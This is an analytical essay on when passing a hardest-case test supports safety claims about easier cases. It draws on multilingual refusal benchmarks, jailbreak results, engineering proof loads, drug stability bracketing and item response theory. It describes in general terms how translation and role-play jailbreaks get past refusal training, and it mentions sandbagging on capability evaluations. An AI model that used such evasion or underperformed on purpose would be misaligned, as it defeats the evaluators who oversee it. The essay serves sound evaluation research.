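# Hardest-Case Tests in AI Safety: When Passing the Hardest Case Supports Claims About Easier Ones

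## The argument from a hardest case and its premises

A hardest-case test puts an AI system under the most demanding condition that an evaluator can find or name, in the hope that a pass will count as evidence about easier, untested conditions. Such a test is appealing because a chatbot accepts any text in any language, so no evaluator can try every input, and one severe test takes much less work than many mild ones. The inference from a pass to the untested conditions depends on three premises, any of which can be false.

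The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI models trained on large amounts of text to perform tasks such as generating, translating or summarising it. That training alone does not particularly incline a model to refuse a request for a poison recipe, so developers add refusal training, a further stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This stage mostly uses English and a few other widely written languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark of safety in West African languages, attributes weaker refusals in other languages to that imbalance, because what the model learns about refusing transfers unevenly to languages far from English.

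Suppose an evaluator translates a few hundred harmful requests into Yoruba, a low-resource language, meaning that the training data contain little text in it (a common cut-off is 0.1% of a web crawl). The model refuses every request, and the evaluator announces that it refuses harmful requests in all languages. The evaluator reasons, plausibly, that a model that refuses in the languages with the least training data should also refuse in languages with more. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports the kind of result that made low-resource languages look like the weak point. Translating harmful prompts into them got past the refusals of GPT-4, a model from 2023, 79% of the time, against under 15% for high-resource languages.

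Written out, the argument runs:

1. *The pass.* The system passed case h (here, harmful requests in Yoruba).
2. *The ranking.* Case h is at least as hard as every case in the target class, which is the full set of cases that the safety claim covers (here, harmful requests in any language).
3. *Monotone difficulty.* A system that passes a case also passes every case that is no harder.

Therefore the system passes every case in the target class.

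The hardest-case inference is the step from the first line to the last. It is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Real systems sometimes pass and sometimes fail, so for them monotone difficulty means that failure never becomes more likely as cases get easier.

### How each premise can fail

Even the premise that the model passed the hardest case is an inference from what happened. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that, in AI evaluation generally, a score is evidence of capability only given some theory of what being capable at the task means, and that evaluators often leave this theory unstated. In the Yoruba test, the unstated assumption is that the model declined because it recognised the harm. It may instead have misunderstood the requests and produced something irrelevant, or it may refuse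 nearly everything in Yoruba, including harmless requests such as soup recipes.

Measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately helps to interpret both failures and passes. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses this control. In low-resource languages, the models often answered the harmful requests while still answering the harmless ones, so a general breakdown in following instructions does not explain the weak refusals. If a model passes by refusing both kinds of request, it has not shown that it can tell them apart. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls a system that does nothing "vacuously safe".

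The grader can also be wrong. Maple and colleagues scored answers with an automated panel of language models, which judged 37.9% of safe responses hazardous and 16.4% of hazardous responses safe. A grader with these error rates would pass about one in six hazardous responses.

The ranking is a claim about every member of the target class, so one counterexample refutes it. Some other language may be harder for this particular model, even English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The target class may also be wider than the evaluator intended. "Refuses harmful requests" seems to cover disguised requests, and people who want forbidden help do disguise them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its training taught it to refuse, for instance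 by wrapping the request in a role-play or writing it in code. When Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful prompts to eight models, first plainly and then in jailbroken form, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. A plain request in Yoruba may well be easier to refuse than a disguised one in English, in which case the Yoruba test was not the hardest case in the class that the claim covers.

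Monotone difficulty fails when a system passes the harder case for a reason that is absent from the easier one. Three of those eight models (Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than they gave to the plain prompts. They may have learned to refuse when they recognized signs of a jailbreak, such as an odd wrapper or stock role-play, which plain requests lack. Maple and colleagues could not distinguish this from the possibility that the models failed to decode the disguised prompts or that the grader misread the disguised answers. If the cause was that the models recognized the jailbreak or could not decode the prompt, then their resistance to the attack was poor evidence about how they treat plain requests.

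Whether those three models break the ranking or break monotone difficulty depends on what "harder" means. The evaluator can choose the definition, but either choice leaves a premise that needs evidence. If "harder" means that this system fails on the case more often, monotone difficulty is true by definition, but nobody can know that Yoruba is the hardest language without testing the others, which the test was meant to avoid. If it means something checkable in advance, such as less training text or a more elaborate attack, the ranking is easy to establish, but monotone difficulty becomes an empirical claim that might be false. The error is hardest to notice when the meaning changes partway through the argument. For example, "Yoruba has the least text of the languages on the list" and "a system that copes with what it finds hardest will cope with the rest" both sound right, but the first ranks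 languages by amount of text and the second ranks them by how often the system fails, so together they don't show that a system that passes in Yoruba will pass in the other languages.

### A maximum and a label

If T is the target class and f(c) is the probability that the system fails on case c, the worst case is defined as the case w in T with the largest f. Then f(c) ≤ f(w) for every c in T, so a system that almost never fails on w almost never fails on any case in T. The ranking and monotone difficulty both hold by definition, so the argument needs no theory of languages or attacks.

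The trouble is finding w. An evaluator tries some subset S of the target class, and

max f(c) over S ≤ max f(c) over T.

Apart from sampling noise, an incomplete search can err only towards reassurance. Red-teaming is such a search. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which people look for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, often by looking for inputs that cause bad behaviour. When a red team finds no successful attack, how much that reveals about T depends on how well the team searched. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, attributes this to an asymmetry between attackers and defenders. Because an attacker needs only one technique that works, while a defender has to withstand many, a system's measured robustness varies with the attacker's budget. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) used stronger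 attacks on 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

The evaluator picks a hardest case by label before testing, based on a visible feature, such as the language with the least data or the attack with the best reputation. This approach is appealing because it takes one test and no search, but labeling a case hardest does not make f(h) the maximum. The evaluator therefore needs evidence about this system to support the ranking, because a case that was hardest for last year's models may not be hardest for this one.

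In many tests, the hardest case has been measured as hardest for some models and is only labeled as hardest for others. Maple and colleagues tried different configurations of each attack on three development models and kept those with the highest attack success rates. Each configuration they kept is therefore the strongest of those they tried on the development models. For the models in the benchmark itself, one of which was also a development model, "strongest" is only a label, because the configurations may rank differently there.

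People argue from worst cases for several reasons, which do not all support the same conclusion. The most direct reason is that somebody is choosing the input. An attacker will deliberately search for a failure that random users would meet once in a million tries. The attacker is not limited to the case the evaluator labelled hardest, so the defender needs to know the actual worst case. Ordinary users can have a similar effect without malice, because they push software towards whatever gets them what they want and so reach unusual inputs more often than chance would predict. Where nothing selects the inputs, how common bad cases are matters much more than whether one exists.

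Cryptographers assume an eavesdropper who reads every message, though few channels have one, because a scheme that stays secret from that eavesdropper stays secret from any weaker one. The hardest-case inference is at its best here because an eavesdropper who reads everything could ignore half of it, and so can do whatever a weaker one can. Both the ranking and monotone difficulty therefore follow from how the cases are defined. Yoruba and English are not related in this way, so a model that refuses a request in Yoruba may still comply with the same request in English.

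A team may also choose a hard test for planning reasons. It may concentrate on pessimistic scenarios because its effort makes the most difference there, or because people tend to underestimate how much will go wrong. Or the system may have a hundred parts that all have to work, so each needs careful examination. These are good reasons to choose a hard test, but they give no reason to think that a system that passes it will also succeed in the other cases.

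A long-standing objection to worst-case standards in machine learning is that no useful model meets them when the target class is rich enough. A model whose failure rate is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, since an average cannot exceed a maximum. But the model with the best worst case may be one that refuses everybody. Some software engineers use a percentile instead, measuring how the system does on all but the worst 1% of cases. This weaker standard seems sensible, provided that the conclusion no longer claims to cover every case.

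### Which results carry over

Even when the ranking and monotone difficulty are both true, they support inferences in two directions only.

| Result of the test | What it supports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The system passes the hardest case | It passes the easier cases | Monotone difficulty, applied directly |
| The system fails an easier case | It fails the harder cases | Had it passed a harder case, it would have passed this one |
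| The system fails the hardest case | Nothing about the easier cases | It could fail there and pass everywhere else |
| The system passes an easier case | Nothing about the harder cases | It could pass there and fail on everything harder |

If a model fails the hardest case, this argument supports no conclusion about easier ones. A model that answers harmful requests in Yoruba might lose some of a reader's trust in general, but it may still refuse the same requests in English every time.

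Passing easier cases may not support claims about harder ones, even though easy tests are plentiful and take little effort to run. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines an earlier claim that the internal pattern that produces refusal in one language works just as well in others. The evidence for that claim came from 14 languages. Although they varied in type, only Yoruba was truly low-resource, so the evidence barely covered languages with little data, where refusal training is probably weakest. Failure rates can also differ widely between easy and hard cases. The eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of violent-crime prompts when asked plainly and 16.67% under attack.

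Tests for dangerous capabilities follow the same logic, except that the evaluator hopes the model will fail the task. Capability elicitation means trying to make a model show the most it can do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lists the usual methods: prompt engineering, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model act as an agent, and fine-tuning on relevant data. The hardest case for the safety claim is the condition that helps the model most. If the model fails with all this help, the evaluator infers that it would also fail with less.

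Evaluators rarely test the dangerous act itself and use a simpler proxy task instead. *Declare and Justify* (2024) states that this approach assumes a model that cannot do the proxy task also cannot do the more complex dangerous one. This inference from failure on an easier case to failure on a harder one holds only if a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous task.

In both versions, the pass is the least certain premise. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that when a model completes a task, it has conclusively shown that it can do at least that much. A failure is not conclusive, because the evaluator may have put in too little effort or the model may have been sandbagging, which is performing below its real ability on a test.

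Developers use inferences like these in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case that relies on a hardest-case test needs separate evidence for the ranking and for monotone difficulty, because the test result is evidence only that the system passed.

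## Hard-case tests in political science, engineering and drug testing

Researchers in older fields argued from hard cases long before AI evaluators did, and they have learned, sometimes from accidents, what else they need to know before a pass in one case supports claims about others. Political scientists began arguing from hard cases because they often have few cases to study. Modern great powers have fought only a handful of wars with each other, so a researcher with a theory about such wars would like one well-chosen war to provide as much evidence as several.

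In 1975 the political scientist Harry Eckstein proposed testing theories against a "crucial case". *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (George and Bennett, 2005) reports his idea as a case that a theory must fit closely to earn confidence, and where a bad fit can't reasonably be dismissed as chance. Eckstein thought such cases were very rare, so he suggested using a least-likely case instead, in which the theory's own variables predict the outcome only weakly. If the outcome happens anyway, the theory gains a good deal of support. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the song lyric about New York, "if I can make it there I can make it anywhere". The inverse inference is that a theory that fails where it should have done best probably fails elsewhere too.

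Robert Michels's *Political Parties* (1911) is the classic example of a hard-case test in political science. Michels held that a small leadership ends up running every large organisation, and he tested this on the socialist parties of the day, above all the German Social Democrats. Their members believed in equality and elected their leaders, many of whom came from the working class. Oligarchy would have been unsurprising in a party of landowners, but Michels argued that if it arose even among socialists, it would arise anywhere.

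Whether the socialists were a least-likely case depends on what causes oligarchy. Michels attributed it mostly to size. He argued that a mass membership cannot deliberate together, so it hires full-time officials, who acquire skills and contacts that make them hard to replace. The German party's ideology made it a hard case for the theory, but it was an easy case in terms of size because it had hundreds of thousands of members. We can therefore infer little from its history about whether a cooperative of twenty people would become an oligarchy.

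Scott Sagan's study of American nuclear weapons, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), has a better-supported ranking. Sagan compared high reliability theory, which is optimistic about organisations' ability to prevent serious accidents with dangerous technology, with normal accidents theory, which is pessimistic. George and Bennett explain that nearly everything about the American arsenal favoured high reliability theory. Leaders gave a high priority to avoiding accidental war, the personnel lived under military discipline and apart from society, there was plenty of money for safety, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. Sagan studied the records of lesser failures and near misses, some of them from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and concluded that only normal accidents theory could explain them. George and Bennett accept this as a convincing basis for generalising, but only to the safety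 of American nuclear weapons as a whole, not to every hazardous technology.

### How much one hard case can prove

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the force of a least-likely case comes from. McKeown (2016), in *Article Review 56*, applies it to an article by Aaron Rapport on hard and easy cases. For a theory T and an observed outcome e,

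P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e).

In a least-likely case P(e given T) is at its lowest, which ought to give pause. The theory itself made the outcome improbable, so taken alone the outcome counts against it. The theory gains only if the outcome was more improbable still on the other explanations, which pull P(e) down. Suppose there is one rival theory, and a researcher starts out thinking the two equally probable. With some invented numbers:

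| Case | Chance of the outcome if the theory is true | Chance if the rival is true | Confidence in the theory if the outcome occurs | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely for the theory, and less likely still for the rival | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| Most likely for the theory, and likely for the rival | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Least likely for both, equally | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

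The top two rows show an asymmetry that Levy describes: success in a hard case or failure in an easy one changes opinion a lot, while the opposite results change it only modestly. In the bottom row, the case is as hard for the theory as in the top row, but the result provides no evidence about the theory. This is why George and Bennett reserve the name "toughest test" for a case that is least likely for the theory and most likely for all its rivals, where the rivals predict a very different outcome.

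The result also depends on the researcher's starting confidence. With the numbers in the top row, a sceptic who gave the theory a 10% chance would end at 53%, compared with 91% for the first researcher. Their estimates would converge over a long run of cases. McKeown points out that they may never converge where cases are scarce, and that researchers are also likely to disagree about which case is the least likely.

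Political scientists disagree about how hard a test a case provides, even in famous studies. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explained the Cuban missile crisis partly by the routines of government organisations and partly by bargaining among officials, instead of treating a government as one rational person, as was usual. Levy calls the crisis a good example of a crucial case because it was "most likely" to fit the rational explanation and "least likely" to fit either alternative. George and Bennett consider it only a moderate test of the explanation from routines, and not the strongest possible test of any of the three. Rapport concludes, in a passage McKeown quotes, that claims about hard and easy tests "can normally be challenged on reasonable grounds".

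Even with an agreed ranking, a single case can mislead. *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously* (Hertog, 2021) calls the older grounds for picking least-likely cases "relatively hazy" and distinguishes two ways this can happen. In a study of schooling and economic growth, a country that expands its schools may grow fast because of good weather rather than schooling. The effect of schooling may also differ between countries, for example because academic training in one of them undermines a productive craft tradition. The second problem weakens the Sinatra inference more. Even if a researcher accounts for the weather and correctly finds that schooling worked in an unpromising country, it may do nothing in a promising one. As a partial remedy, Hertog suggests studying cases in contrasting pairs. Levy's conditions instead make the result easier to interpret. The theory should make fairly precise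 predictions, measurement error should be low, and the researcher should write down beforehand what evidence would count against the theory.

Beach and Pedersen (2018), in *Selecting appropriate cases when tracing causal mechanisms*, go further and argue that least-likely cases are unsuitable for studying mechanisms. They treat a mechanism as a system of interacting parts that carries causal force from a cause to an outcome, and they treat causation as deterministic. They advise researchers who want to see such a system at work to choose only typical cases, where the cause, the outcome and the surrounding conditions that the mechanism needs are all present. This conflicts with using least-likely cases because, as Levy says, a case can be least likely when it does not fully satisfy the theory's conditions. If the outcome appears there anyway, some other mechanism may have produced it.

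In a blog post replying to the paper, the political scientist Rohlfing remarked that most-likely and least-likely cases had been one of the few things in qualitative research that nobody seemed to dispute, because researchers considered them an asset in causal analysis. Sagan's book is a better argument for such cases than long agreement. Sagan chose a case for its difficulty and followed events inside the nuclear command step by step, which is the kind of work Beach and Pedersen have in mind. The case was difficult because discipline, money and attention worked against accidents, but the conditions that normal accidents theory blames for accidents were still present. So the objection seems right about cases that are hard because a needed condition is missing, but too strong for cases that are hard because something works against the predicted outcome. The textbook chapter *Case Selection*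 advises wariness of any generic rule, since the best case to study depends on the researcher's starting model and question.

### Overloading a crane

Engineers can often order cases more firmly, because they can put a number on the load. A safety factor is the load at which a part should fail divided by the greatest load the designer expects it to carry. A hook that breaks at 50 tonnes and never lifts more than 10 has a safety factor of 5. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson's *Generalizing the Safety Factor Approach* (2006) lists what engineers want this margin to cover: heavier loads or worse material than they foresaw, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Loads and material strength vary along a scale, so a designer can measure the variation and choose a margin to match. But whether a thicker hook helps against an unknown mechanism depends on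 what that mechanism turns out to be.

A safety factor is a calculation about a design. Proof loading is a test of the finished object: an inspector hangs 12.5 tonnes on a crane rated for 10, and passes the crane if it holds. Let R be the crane's strength, meaning the load at which it would break, and let p be the proof load. Once the crane has survived,

P(R ≤ s given R > p) = 0 for every load s up to p.

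For loads above p, the test improves reliability only modestly. If 2% of cranes of this make would break by 12.5 tonnes and 3% by 14 tonnes, then about 1% of the cranes that pass a 12.5-tonne test would break by 14 tonnes, down from 3%.

This single test gives a bound of zero because the load on the crane physically passes through 10 tonnes as it increases to 12.5. The hard test therefore includes the easier ones, much as a stronger eavesdropper in cryptography can do whatever a weaker one can.

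The bound holds only for the kind of load tested, at the time of the test. Builders put the steel in a simple concrete beam along its lower face, because a weight on top stretches that face. The beam may therefore carry ten tonnes pressing down but crack under far less pushing up. Corrosion lowers R over the years, so an old certificate may overstate what a crane can hold now. Repeated loads far below R can also grow a crack until the part breaks. Holding 12.5 tonnes once therefore does not show that a crane can lift 8 tonnes a hundred thousand times, because the repeated lift is not an easier version of the same task, even though each load is lighter.

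The overload can also change the thing under test. Before the Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, its makers loaded a section of the cabin to about twice its working pressure and then pressurised it repeatedly. It lasted about 18,000 cycles. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Engineers later worked out that the overload had stretched the metal at its most stressed points, and that when the pressure came off, the surrounding structure squeezed those points, which slowed the growth of cracks. The tested section was therefore more resistant to cracking than the aircraft it represented. An overload can also lengthen an existing crack without breaking the part, which then enters service weaker than it was before the test. In both cases the measurement was correct, but applying it to other conditions was a mistake.

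### Testing the ends of a range

Drug makers have to show that a medicine stays within its specification until its expiry date, so they store samples and test them for years. Suppose a tablet comes in three strengths (50, 75 and 100 mg) and three bottle sizes, and the maker tests three batches of each combination, for a total of 27 sets of samples. Guideline Q1D (2002) of the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common rules, permits a shortcut called bracketing. The maker tests only the 50 and 100 mg tablets, and only in the smallest and largest bottles, which reduces the total to 12 sets.

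If d(x) is how much a tablet of strength x deteriorates by its expiry date, bracketing assumes that

d(x) ≤ max(d(50), d(100)) for every strength x between 50 and 100.

This is a weaker assumption than monotone difficulty. It holds if strong tablets deteriorate faster, if weak ones do, or if the middle strength keeps best, and it fails only if a strength in the middle deteriorates faster than both ends. The maker need not know which end is worse, because both are tested. If the two ends differ, then under the guideline, the maker treats everything in between as no more stable than the worse end.

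Most of the guideline's conditions are there to exclude that possibility. Bracketing is acceptable only if the maker can show that the chosen extremes really are the extremes. This is clearest for a range of tablets pressed from different amounts of the same granules, because little except size can differ. If the proportions of drug and filler change with strength, the maker has to justify the design, for instance with data showing that the strengths age alike. If the strengths contain different inactive ingredients, the maker should generally not use bracketing. When both the bottle size and the amount of medicine in it vary, the biggest and smallest bottles may not be the extremes for stability. Stability depends on how much moisture and oxygen reach each tablet, which varies with the bottle's wall thickness, closure, surface area and empty space, so tablets could degrade fastest in a middle-sized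 bottle with thin walls.

Toxicologists also use safety factors, as Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson discuss. They commonly divide the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals by 100, allowing a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among humans. This assumes that smaller doses are safer, which is usually true. Hormones are the best-known possible exception. Vom Saal and colleagues (1997) fed pregnant mice diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, and later weighed the prostates of their adult sons. Daily doses of 0.02 to 2 nanograms per gram of body weight enlarged the prostate, while 200 nanograms shrank it. Testing only the highest dose, on the assumption that it would reveal any harm the drug could do, would have shown the opposite of the effect at a hundredth of that dose. Testing only the lowest and highest doses would also have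 missed the enlargement, which occurred at doses in between.

Ashby and colleagues tried to reproduce the low-dose result in 1999 and could not, and toxicologists still argue about how often such curves occur. A test at 200 nanograms could not have settled that argument, so Ashby and colleagues had to measure the low doses. A less disputed example comes from antibiotics. Eagle and Musselman showed in 1948 that penicillin kills some bacteria in the laboratory more slowly at high concentrations than at moderate ones.

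Researchers who know the mechanism behind an extreme result can better judge how far it applies to less extreme cases. Very large doses of saccharin gave rats bladder tumours, which suggested that it might also be dangerous for people. Researchers traced the tumours to a precipitate that forms in rats' urine at those doses and irritates the bladder, and in 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. George and Bennett use high-dose cancer research as a comparison when they advise social scientists who build theories from extreme cases. A finding from an extreme case may not apply to milder ones if effects are nonlinear or begin only above a threshold, but identifying the mechanism may allow a limited inference.

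Practitioners in each field require a mechanism or data to justify the ordering before they accept the bound. The crane inspector has a load that passes through every smaller load as it rises, and the drug maker has a common formula or earlier measurements. The political scientist usually has only a theory, often the one under test, and tends to get the weakest conclusions. A drug maker who cannot justify the ordering has to test the middle of the range as well, which is expensive. A strong jailbreak on a language model need not contain the weaker ones, so someone who tests with one cannot justify the ordering as the crane inspector does.

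## What it means for one case to be harder than another

Cases in a safety test seldom contain one another the way a crane's heavier load contains a lighter one. So an evaluator who says a request is harder to refuse in Yoruba than in English usually means that test-takers fail it more often in Yoruba, and must specify which test-takers. The evaluator can ask people how hard each case is, count how often the system being tested fails it, or average the failure rates of many systems. These methods often rank the same cases differently.

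### Hard for whom

Exam boards measure difficulty by trying questions out on students. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, collected over 4,000 questions with difficulty ratings from such trials, including 667 from the American medical licensing exam. They asked more than 20 language models to predict how hard students would find each question. The average rank correlation between the predictions and the students' results was 0.28, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The models' predictions were closer to each other than to the students' results. They also had the models answer the questions, and calculated each question's difficulty from which models got it wrong. The resulting ranking resembled the students' even less, and many questions that students struggled with were trivial for the models.

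Features that seem to indicate difficulty are unreliable too. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the recorded answers of thousands of models, then compared these estimates with school grade, length and number of reasoning steps. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, questions with more steps tended to be harder for the models (a correlation of 0.49). On MATH, a set of competition problems, there was almost no correlation (−0.08). An evaluator who uses the amount of training text to rank languages by difficulty is relying on a feature of this kind.

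The hardest-case inference requires ranking cases by how often the system itself fails on them, because the safety claim is about that system. To estimate this failure rate, an evaluator runs the system K times on each case and calculates the share of runs that fail. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that difficulty also depends on what counts as success, since a task that is hard to solve in one attempt may be much easier when several are allowed.

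Repeated attempts help an attacker get past a model's refusals, and they can change which case is hardest for the model. Suppose that in language X, every harmful request has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt. In language Y, the same one in ten harmful requests always get a harmful answer, and the rest never do. If an attacker sends a random harmful request once, it succeeds 5% of the time in X and 10% in Y, so Y is harder for the model. If the attacker sends that request 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 64% in X but still only 10% in Y, so X is harder.

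The ranking may also change with a model's settings. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 contest maths problems with difficulty scores from secondary school students. They trained simple predictors on a model's internal activations to forecast which problems the model would solve. When they let GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, reason for longer before answering, the correlation between the predicted difficulty for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

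Averaging accuracy over many systems smooths out the quirks of each one, but *RIDE* (2025), which tested 35 models on 2,000 maths questions, objects that this gives every model's answers equal weight. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, instead estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, where an item is a single question or case. In *RIDE*, these difficulty estimates and average accuracy had similar correlations with human ratings, so using item response theory did not bring the ranking much closer to people's.

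### Orders without a hardest case

For one system and one way of scoring, every case has a failure rate, so any two cases can be compared. Mathematicians call such an order total. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. An evaluator gets a partial order by requiring several systems to agree. If f_s(c) is the rate at which system s fails case c, the stricter definition is that

c is at least as hard as d if f_s(c) ≥ f_s(d) for every system s.

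If one system fails c more often and another fails d more often, neither case ranks above the other.

Ranking cases by their features produces the same gaps. A plain request in Yoruba ranks higher than an English role-play on scarcity of data but lower on disguise, so these features alone don't determine which is harder. A disguised request in Yoruba ranks high on both, but it is the hardest of the three only if the two difficulties don't interfere with each other. They could interfere because a model that reads Yoruba poorly may fail to decode the disguise.

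When cases are only partially ordered by difficulty, there can be several cases that no other case exceeds, and no single hardest one. The evaluator can still test all of these, because in a finite target class every other case is easier than at least one of them. Drug makers do something similar when they test both the weakest and the strongest tablet. Testing them all works well when there are two or three, but the evaluator can skip fewer cases as the number of unrelated reasons for difficulty grows.

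### From a perfect scale to crossing curves

The strictest model of a common order is the Guttman scale, on which anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. A person who scores 7 out of 12 must therefore have passed the seven easiest items. Of the 4,096 possible patterns of passes and failures on 12 items, only 13 fit the scale. The scale assumes monotone difficulty with no allowance for chance. Koopman and Braeken (2024), in *Investigating the Ordering Structure of Clustered Items Using Nonparametric Item Response Theory*, consider such a scale impossible to build in practice except for a trivial number of items.

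Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual puzzles, comes closer than most tests, because each series of puzzles runs from easy to hard. In *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, Myszkowski (2020) examined 499 students' answers to the test's last 12 puzzles. The answers contained 2,021 pairs of puzzles, about four per student, in which a student solved the harder puzzle but failed the easier one. Such a pair is called a Guttman error.

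The Rasch model allows for such errors by making each pass a matter of probability. If a test-taker has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, the chance of a pass is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the chance of a pass is 50% when ability equals difficulty. For refusals, a pass is a safe response and θ measures how robustly the system refuses. A system with θ = 2 passes an item with b = 0 88% of the time and an item with b = 1 73% of the time. At θ = −1 the rates are 27% and 12%. A larger b always lowers the chance of a pass, so the items have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker.

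The Rasch model assumes that every item has a curve of the same shape, so it produces one common order of difficulty whether or not the test-takers share one. Kordi et al. and Li et al. both used this method to compute difficulty for AI models, so their scores cannot show that the AI models agree on which questions are harder.

The two-parameter model drops the assumption of a common shape:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

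The new parameter a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. Suppose item A has a = 2 and b = 0, and item B has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

| Ability θ | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | Harder item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 68% | B |
| −0.17 | 42% | 42% | Neither |
| −1 | 12% | 32% | A |

The curves cross where 2θ = 0.5(θ − 0.5), which gives θ = −1/6, or about −0.17. Suppose an evaluator tries both items on weak systems, finds that A is harder and adopts A as the hardest case. That ranking is correct for weak systems, but it reverses above the crossing point. A strong system later passes A 98% of the time, and the evaluator infers that it would do at least as well on B. In fact, it fails B about one time in three.

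The curves of any two items with different values of a cross exactly once, but sometimes at an ability level far from that of any system of interest. For example, an item with a = 1.1 and b = 0 crosses one with a = 1 and b = 1 at θ = −10, where a system would pass either about once in 60,000 attempts. If every system of interest is far more able than that, the second item is harder for all of them. An evaluator therefore needs to know where the curves cross as well as whether they do.

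Data from language models favour the more flexible curves. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* chose the two-parameter model over the one-parameter model for refusals because it fitted better. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that the fit to most of their benchmark data improved again with a third parameter, c, for lucky guesses:

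P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

A floor of this kind can make curves cross even when a is the same for both items. Someone who knows nothing is more likely to correctly answer a hard multiple-choice question with four options than a simple question with no options, because a guess among four is right a quarter of the time. Refusal tests can have a similar floor. A model that understands no Yoruba gives no harmful help when asked in Yoruba, while a slightly better model may understand enough to comply.

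Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that, under the two-parameter model, a test-taker with higher θ has a better chance on every item. The model therefore ranks systems the same way on every item, but it can order items differently for different systems. The hardest-case inference moves from one item to another within a single system, so it needs the order of items to stay the same across systems.

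Real models do not always keep even the order of systems. Luo and colleagues compared two variants of Mistral 7B, a small language model, on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One variant got 109 right and the other 113. The first did about 30 percentage points better where the correct option was A, and the second about 35 points better where it was C. To describe such differences, the researchers place systems and items on a map and subtract the distance between them:

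log-odds of a pass = θ − b − distance(system, item).

The harder of two items for one system can be the easier one for an equally able system at a different place on this map. The distance can reflect something as superficial as the letter of the right answer.

In 1971, the political scientist Rob Mokken took another approach that assumed no formula for the curves. His basic model, monotone homogeneity, requires only that the chance of passing each item never falls as ability rises. His stricter model, double monotonicity, also requires that the curves of different items do not cross. For items that test-takers either pass or fail, this gives invariant item ordering. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) defines this to mean that if one item is harder than another for one examinee, it is harder for all of them. The paper also gives a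 counterexample from a different testing model, in which item 6 is harder than item 1 for people who lack the skill but easier for people who have it.

| Model | Same order of systems on every item? | Same order of items for every system? |
|---|---|---|
| Guttman scale | Yes | Yes |
| Rasch | Yes | Yes |
| Two-parameter | Yes | Only if all items have the same a |
| Luo and colleagues' map | Not in general | Not in general |
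| Mokken, monotone homogeneity | Yes | Not in general |
| Mokken, double monotonicity | Yes | Yes |

The survey *Item Response Theory* (2021) notes that analysts using Mokken's method only sometimes add the assumption that curves do not cross. *A Mokken scale analysis of the Kessler-6 screening measure* shows why this caution is reasonable. In that study, 6,450 older people in China answered six questions about psychological distress. Agreement with every question rose steadily with distress, but the order of the questions was too inconsistent to use. Several curves nearly coincided, so people could easily differ over which symptom came first.

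### The same item in two groups

An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. A maths problem about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game than for equally able pupils who have. A group's lower average score on the item does not establish this, because that group may be less able overall. The group has to do worse on the item than its results on the other items would predict.

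Translating a test item often changes how hard it is. Dhar and colleagues tested just over 100 models on 250 school maths problems in 11 languages and on 400 MMLU questions in each of seven languages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language and put the languages on one scale using the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. They then checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than its English original. On average, 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions had shifted significantly. Among the shifted items, the chance of a correct answer differed by roughly 38 percentage points.

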